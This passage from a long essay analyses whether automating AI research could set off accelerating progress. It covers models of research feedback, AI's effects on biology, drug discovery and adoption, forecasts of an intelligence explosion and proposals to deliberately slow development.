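where $b_{11}$ and $b_{22}$ are the fields' effects on themselves, and $b_{12}$ and $b_{21}$ are their effects on each other. In the example, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which exceeds 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. With the weaker link from chips to software, the left-hand side is only 0.10. For larger networks, the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the table, a single number that sums up the strength of all its loops, is above 1. It is about 1.04 in the first case and 0.97 in the second.

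Medical discoveries contribute much less to AI research than better chips do. If they add nothing to software or chip research, medicine can't affect whether the loop accelerates, but it can still benefit from it. How much a field benefits depends on how fast its ideas get harder to find. With the same help from software as chips receive, a field whose effect on itself is 0.4 could improve by 6 ÷ 0.6, or 10 per cent a year. If the effect is −2.1, it could improve by only 6 ÷ 3.1, or 1.9 per cent a year.

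The figure of −2.1 is an estimate for the whole American economy from Bloom's research group, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024). The paper also cites a later study that puts the same quantity between 1.02 and 1.24 and finds no sign that ideas are running out. The later estimate would mean knowledge alone could make research accelerate, which is hard to reconcile with American growth staying near 2 per cent through the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose. Still, economists disagree so much about the past that they can't say with much confidence how strongly the rest of the economy would respond to better AI.

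### More output, more chips

Better AI also raises a company's revenue or attracts investors, and the company spends the money on more chips and data, which make its AI better. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly already happening within individual companies, even though AI's measured effect on national income is small.

The formula adds this economic feedback to the research loop, which had a strength of about 0.56 in the earlier calibration. In the same calibration, each 2.72-fold increase in training compute raised capability by 6.5 index points. If each further index point led a company to buy 7 per cent more training compute, the economic loop would add 0.07 × 6.5, or about 0.46, and the total would just pass 1. If data and experimental compute were also counted, a smaller increase in spending would be enough. But nobody has measured how much companies' spending responds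 to better models. AI companies' revenues have grown about threefold a year, but investors fund most of their spending and can withdraw.

Turning money into computing power also takes time, because new data centres and chip factories need land, electricity and permission. At least 20 American data centre projects fell through in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. Chip production gets the highest odds although it depends on building factories and is the slowest loop. One likely reason is that a second identical factory nearly doubles the supply of chips, whereas a second identical research team may find the same ideas as the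 first. Two of Davidson's co-authors did the mathematical work behind these odds, so the odds are not independent support for the network model.

In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other fields lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite in the equations. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Almeida and colleagues, who also ran simulations based on American data, concluded that explosive growth would need a very specific and perhaps unlikely combination of parameter values. Their models treat research as a single field, so they leave out the feedback between fields that drives the newer result. But that result assumes fully automated software research, which no company had achieved by late 2026. Neither simulation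 can show how well AI does in laboratory research that needs physical tests.

### Protein designs from a language model

A computer can produce thousands of protein designs, but somebody has to make a protein to find out what it does. In November 2026 OpenAI published laboratory tests of proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2, a general-purpose language model. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that the model received the structures of five target proteins, marked to show where a small new protein should attach, and wrote code that generated suitable shapes. SolubleMPNN, a specialised biology model, then proposed sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that should fold into those shapes, and other specialised models helped select candidates.

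OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, tested 322 candidates, and 35 of them (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets. More than half of these bound to the immune protein IL-17A, and only one bound to the protein TrkA. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported higher success rates, although such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs and what they count as binding. Onava's rate is still useful because a laboratory can test a few hundred candidates and continue with the best.

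In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 also did part of SolubleMPNN's job, proposing new sequences for known small proteins. The results varied by target, with 75 of 88 designs binding to one protein and 8 of 59 to another. Of 107 designs for three new shapes, 14 bound.

These results bear on the split between narrow and broad capabilities because nobody built GPT-6 specifically for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* suggests, based on the models' written reasoning and code, that they draw on general knowledge of mathematics, physics and chemistry. Xinming Tu of the company Phylo similarly found that Anthropic's latest Claude models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than models trained specially on protein sequences, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises a report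 in *Nature*. If general models keep improving at biology, more of the progress inside AI companies will reach other sciences than a strict split between the two would imply.

Some scientists told *Nature* that the language models may partly be reproducing their training data. OpenAI's best evidence against this is a pair of sequences that GPT-6.2 proposed for the same new shape. The sequences differed at 44 positions and both showed signs of binding, but one pair can't rule out memorisation in other cases. The models were also clearly worse than specialised ones at predicting a protein's complete structure, and OpenAI's head of life sciences research said that key stages still need specialised systems.

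Specialised models have made useful predictions too. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review of large biology models, describes how researchers used one called Geneformer to simulate deleting genes. The simulation suggested targets for treating cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, and later experiments supported them. In another case, protein language models guided changes that made antibodies bind better, though the models had not been trained for that task.

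### From a molecule to a medicine

Binding is an early step towards a drug. As Thanh Niên's *GPT-6 của OpenAI tiến vào lĩnh vực thiết kế protein* points out, researchers must still show that a protein is stable, has the right biological effect, is safe and helps patients.

The best-documented drug to have come this far with AI's help is rentosertib, from the company Insilico Medicine, for a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose the protein to target and then design the molecule. Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported a 71-patient trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. After 12 weeks, the amount of air that patients on the highest dose could breathe out had risen by an average of 98 millilitres, while it had fallen by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Only 18 patients received that dose and the margins of error overlapped, so a larger trial could produce a different result.

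Insilico has said it took about 18 months to get from the start of the project to a candidate drug. The results of this mid-stage trial came more than three years later. Even instant design would therefore have cut the time to these results by well under half, and larger trials normally follow before approval.

AI could also help by improving the drug candidates that enter trials. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many drugs discovered with AI had succeeded at each stage. Of the 24 that had completed the first stage, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. Of the 10 that had completed the second, which tests whether a drug works, 4 succeeded, which is about normal. AI may therefore have become good at designing safe molecules but not yet better at identifying what causes a disease, though ten drugs are too few to be sure. Jayatunga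 and colleagues calculated that if these rates held, a drug's chance of getting from its first human trial to approval would rise from 5–10 per cent to 9–18 per cent. The same number of trials would then produce nearly twice as many medicines, although each would still take as long to test.

### More papers on fewer topics

In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Qianyue Hao and three co-authors used 41 million papers to examine AI's effect across the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics almost 5 per cent smaller, and follow-on engagement between scientists was 22 per cent lower. The study suggests that AI draws researchers towards questions with plenty of data.

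The threefold difference does not measure uplift as defined earlier, because productive scientists may be more likely to take up AI. Most of the papers also predate capable language models. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues studied those models' effect on preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They found that authors who appeared to use a language model posted about a third more papers on the main server for physics and computing, and over 50% more on those for biology and social science. They also found that polished writing had become a poor guide to a paper's quality. Some of the extra papers may therefore only add work for reviewers, who were already a bottleneck.

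In materials science, one automated test could not reliably tell new materials from known ones. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. It identified its products automatically from X-ray patterns. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the patterns and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials, and that many of its products were probably known compounds with their atoms arranged less regularly than predicted. MIT has disowned a well-known 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on AI in a materials laboratory, so the paper is not usable evidence.

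### Do people and organisations set the pace?

Even a proven invention changes little until people use it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI could transform society and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

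Electricity is a useful comparison because the cause of the delay is clear. Electric motors were good enough long before they raised productivity much, but owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from them. Many factories at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The big gains in productivity came decades later, once each machine had its own motor and managers could rearrange the factory floor around the work.

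Companies seem to be at a similar early stage with AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69 per cent used AI, but 89 per cent of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a per cent a year. American executives expected 2.25 per cent over the same period.

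Those expectations predate most of the AI progress of 2026, and the executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, so their forecasts deserve less weight than their reports of what had already happened. "Using AI" can also mean many different things, and a United States government survey that asked a different question found that only 18 per cent of businesses used AI in December 2025. Firms can thus adopt AI widely and still change very little about how they work.

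Critics doubt that past technologies are a good guide to AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, argues that superintelligent AI could bring changes far larger than "normal" suggests. A more specific objection is that AI can do some of the work of its own adoption. Electric motors could not help redesign the factories that used them, but an AI agent can connect a company's old databases, rewrite its procedures and train its staff. An agent can also operate software designed for people, so the company may not have to replace its systems first.

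New firms could also change the economy faster than executives at existing firms expect, if they organise their work around AI from the start and take customers from older rivals. In the survey, younger firms were more likely to use AI, and Yotzov and colleagues note that their sample excludes firms that have yet to open.

This reply is convincing for delays caused by work, such as paperwork and programming, but much weaker for delays caused by waiting for a result or for permission. AI agents may prepare a trial application in an afternoon and find suitable patients sooner, but they can't shorten a 12-week course of treatment or make a regulator trust them.

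Kapoor and colleagues ask whether society can reduce such delays too. They criticise people who end the discussion after pointing out that clinical trials take years, and ask what prevents researchers from testing more drugs in computer simulations. A simulation that regulators trusted would give medicine a fast verifier, like those that have helped AI progress so quickly in programming and mathematics. But to show that its predictions are right, researchers would first have to compare them with the results of many real trials, which take as long as they do now.

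## Forecasts built on the feedback loop

How soon AI could help other fields depends partly on how fast AI itself improves, and several groups have used the equations of the feedback loop to estimate dates and probabilities for that improvement. The forecaster first chooses a milestone, such as the day when AI can do all the work of AI research, and estimates how much faster research will be from then on. The returns to research and the bottlenecks then determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so the forecaster gives each one a range. A computer picks a value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If AI improves a thousandfold within a year in 60 per cent of the runs, the forecast probability of that event is 60 per cent.

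### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the day a company deploys AI that can fully automate AI research. They hold the stock of chips fixed and ask how far better software alone could go. Their simulation draws three inputs:

- The initial speed-up. Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was before.
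- The return to research (doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort). It starts between 0.4 and 3.6, and it falls as the software approaches its limit.
- The distance to that limit. Efficiency can still rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten.

Davidson and Houlden measure the outcome in years of progress at the recent pace, using *effective compute*, the amount of computing power that older methods would need to match a newer model. This measure counts both extra chips and better software. It had been growing about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold gain. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance of at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of at least ten.

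A simplified calculation shows how the first two inputs work. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year, so that it doubled every 7.6 months. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes just under a month. If we ignore the limit and set $\lambda$ to 1, a thousandfold gain (about ten doublings) takes this long:

| Initial speed-up | Return of 0.7 | Return of 1.2 | Return of 2 |
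|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 17 years | 24 months | 13 months |
| 8 times | 51 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 32 times | 13 months | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |

With a return of 0.7, the feedback loop fades, but a large enough jump at the start still produces three years of progress in little more than a year. A forecast of very fast progress therefore doesn't have to assume self-sustaining acceleration. In the table, values within Davidson and Houlden's ranges give anything from three weeks to 17 years, so the result is not very informative until somebody narrows the inputs.

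The limit hardly affects the 60 per cent figure, because even its lowest value allows three factors of ten. It affects the 20 per cent figure a great deal, because ten years of progress needs ten factors of ten, which is impossible in any run where the limit drawn is between 6 and 10. The limit is also the input with the weakest support. In a comment under the paper, Davidson explains that the range came from interviewing people about possible improvements and having others review their guesses. He accepts that the range should be much wider, which would make the most dramatic explosions more likely.

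### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a small group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In the scenario, coding agents set off an intelligence explosion in mid-2027 and superintelligence arrives by early 2028 (summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*). The group's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from existing AI instead of a hypothetical automated researcher, so it produces calendar dates. It also allows the supply of chips to grow.

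In the first stage, AI takes over all of a company's coding. To predict when this will happen, the forecasters extend the trend in METR's time horizon, guess how long a horizon the milestone requires, and correct for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with research. In the second stage, AI matches the best human researcher in taste, and people are no longer needed for AI research. The third stage ends in superintelligence, which the group defines as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

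Faster coding soon stops helping much in this model, because the company has too few chips to test everything its agents write. The third stage therefore depends mainly on taste. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. If the gain from taste is larger, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without new chips. Otherwise, the explosion fizzles out until the company gets more chips. Both outcomes occur in the simulations.

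Davidson and Houlden infer the strength of the feedback loop mainly from past efficiency gains, which have at least been measured. Research taste is arguably closer to what matters, but researchers barely agree when they judge the same proposals, so it is hard to tell how fast a model's taste is improving. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the inputs to its forecast are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

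According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing just one of the model's 33 inputs could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. This input describes whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. Suppose AI needs ten more doublings to reach a milestone and the next takes four months. If all ten take four months, AI reaches the milestone in 40 months. If each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, it takes 26 months, and if each takes 10 per cent more, 64 months. These cases are hard to distinguish with only a few years of data. METR's own model has only eight inputs and is much easier to check, but using fewer inputs doesn't make the future less uncertain.

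Forecasters also adjust their models' results. With inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, a member of the group, the model gave a median of late 2030 for fully automated coding. Lifland moved the median to mid-2032, with an 80 per cent range from mid-2027 to 2085, to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. He also raised the probability of superintelligence within three years of that milestone from the model's 43 per cent to 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy.

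### What forecasters have said

The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than who answers it. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, academics' median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

In METR's pilot study *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (August 2025), forecasters estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it did from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would mean growing at least three times as fast as in those six years. The median estimate was 20 per cent among eight specialists in forecasting AI and 8 per cent among ten superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on general forecasting questions.

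METR then asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the specialists' barely moved, to 20.5 per cent. Given this assumption, the two groups largely agreed, but both still thought a tripling unlikely. Evidence that AI could beat people at day-long tasks hardly changed anyone's mind, since many participants expected that anyway. A few different answers could have shifted the medians, because the groups were small and individual answers sometimes differed by orders of magnitude. The deadline is also close, because the last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027.

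Several people published forecasts in 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described his as reluctant in the newsletter issue *Automating AI Research*. He based it mainly on benchmark trends, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made his in an essay quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, appeared on Patel's podcast, in an episode that thezvi summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Ege Erdil, a co-author of the 2024 survey on estimating returns to research, took part in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November. Thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* covers the AI Futures Project's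 November update.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI could build its own successor with no human involved | 30 per cent by 2027, over 60 per cent by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
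| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | About 20 per cent before 2029 |

Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. One person could hold both Clark's and Erdil's views about the end of 2028, although they seem far apart, because an AI that builds its successor unaided may build one that is only slightly better. Someone who gives full automation a 60 per cent chance, and expects an explosion in a third of those cases, would give an explosion a 20 per cent chance, as Erdil does.

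### Where optimists and sceptics part company

Forecasters disagree partly about what to extrapolate. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can grade, and that AI does much worse on the messier work inside companies. By his account, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. This is a serious objection to the AI Futures Model, which relies on METR's trend. But company data also depend on which tasks employees delegate, and employees may be slow to hand over work that a new model could do.

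Others accept that AI progress has been accelerating but dispute that this can continue. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. Rising costs alone don't rule out acceleration, as the history of computer chips suggests, so the argument also requires an estimate of how much each improvement adds to research.

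Patel expects AI research to follow the path of mathematics, where models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a famous open problem within about three years. He thinks progress in both fields comes largely from applying enormous persistence to easy gains that people have missed. Persistence works when failure is easy to detect, and a proof checker detects it with far less time and compute than a large training run does. Wen and colleagues' agents could get their results scored quickly and did very well, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had no such score and gave up on good questions too soon. Patel's comparison therefore holds only to the extent that companies can score AI research in small experiments.

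Forecasters also disagree about what would happen after a speed-up. METR's pilot asked about four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling within a year. The specialists' median estimate was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained when METR told both groups to assume a tenfold acceleration. The specialists generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that human-level AI had arrived, while the superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit its effects. Some people who sound sceptical about AI research may instead doubt that the rest of the world can change quickly.

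### Checking forecasts against events

According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR later estimated a speed-up of about 2 times at Anthropic, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. Some of that speed-up had other causes, but roughly allowing for them still leaves about 1.7 times from AI. Greenblatt's range was therefore probably too low, though its top is the same as the bottom of METR's. Greenblatt had also made an earlier revision in the wrong direction in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), cutting the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 per cent to 15, partly because very fast growth in the time horizon looked unlikely.

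The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. Its December 2025 model put fully automated coding three to five years later than its previous model had, mainly because of modelling changes and partly because of new data. By April 2026, coding agents had improved faster than expected, and the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calculated that events were unfolding about 65 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a pace that would bring automated coding in 2028. After METR's report in November, Lifland moved his median for an AI that outperforms the best human researchers from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had put the chance of benchmark trends accelerating as much as they did at only about 4 per cent.

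The group named METR's report as the biggest reason it changed its forecast, and others revised theirs after the same report. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters. Any mistake in the redacted parts of the report would affect several of the forecasts.

Comparing forecasts with one year's results can show that a narrow range was overconfident, but it is weak evidence of who forecasts best. In METR's pilot, specialists gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple in time, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent. If it does triple, the specialists will have given the actual outcome 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is moderate evidence in their favour. If it doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the actual outcome only 1.15 times the probability that the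 specialists did (92 per cent against 80). We would need many such questions to tell good judgement from luck, and forecasts about the feedback loop mostly concern a single event.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns this forecast into testable conditions and gives reasons to doubt it. The mathematical results of 2026 make the forecast look much more plausible for mathematics, but the weakness of agents in open-ended research still counts against it for most other disciplines.

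### Slowing the loop deliberately

Christiano and the AI Futures Project both make their forecasts conditional on nobody slowing down AI development. If companies or governments do slow it down and superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2027, that wouldn't prove the forecasts wrong. The forecasts may even help to prevent what they describe, if they frighten people into acting.

People inside the industry pressed for such action. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators permanently in each company, followed by common limits among companies in democratic countries and then a global agreement. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic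 co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believed that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment.

His second essay, published on 30 November, proposed a way to slow the loop. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a possible legal requirement to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days before using new models that advance the frontier for such work, except for safety research. The company had also postponed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks.

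In the earlier example, with a feedback ratio of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a 90-day wait would raise the minimum doubling time from ten months to about 15. If automation had already cut the cycle to one month, the wait would raise the minimum from 1.7 months to 6.8. The rule would therefore have little effect while development is slow, but its effect would grow as the loop sped up.

The waiting period restrains the feedback loop less than Amodei's comparison to a control rod in a nuclear reactor suggests. A control rod absorbs neutrons, so each splitting atom sets off fewer others, which corresponds to lowering the feedback ratio. A waiting period only spaces out the generations and leaves the ratio unchanged, unless the tests done during it keep a model out of research altogether. During the wait, older models can also keep improving the company's code and tools.

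Critics attack the proposal from both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not the officials who would control it, and that large laboratories would shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing development is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first.

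That worry also applies to his own plan. He estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so two to four 90-day waits could use up the lead if Chinese companies didn't wait as well. An agreement looked distant after the September essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese side dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook".

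In his lectures, introduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano calls for companies to slow down now, while they build the security and oversight they would need to slow down later. A waiting period like Amodei's begins only once the stronger model exists. Christiano told Patel that if a company built a very powerful system and then held it back for safety, there was a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen.
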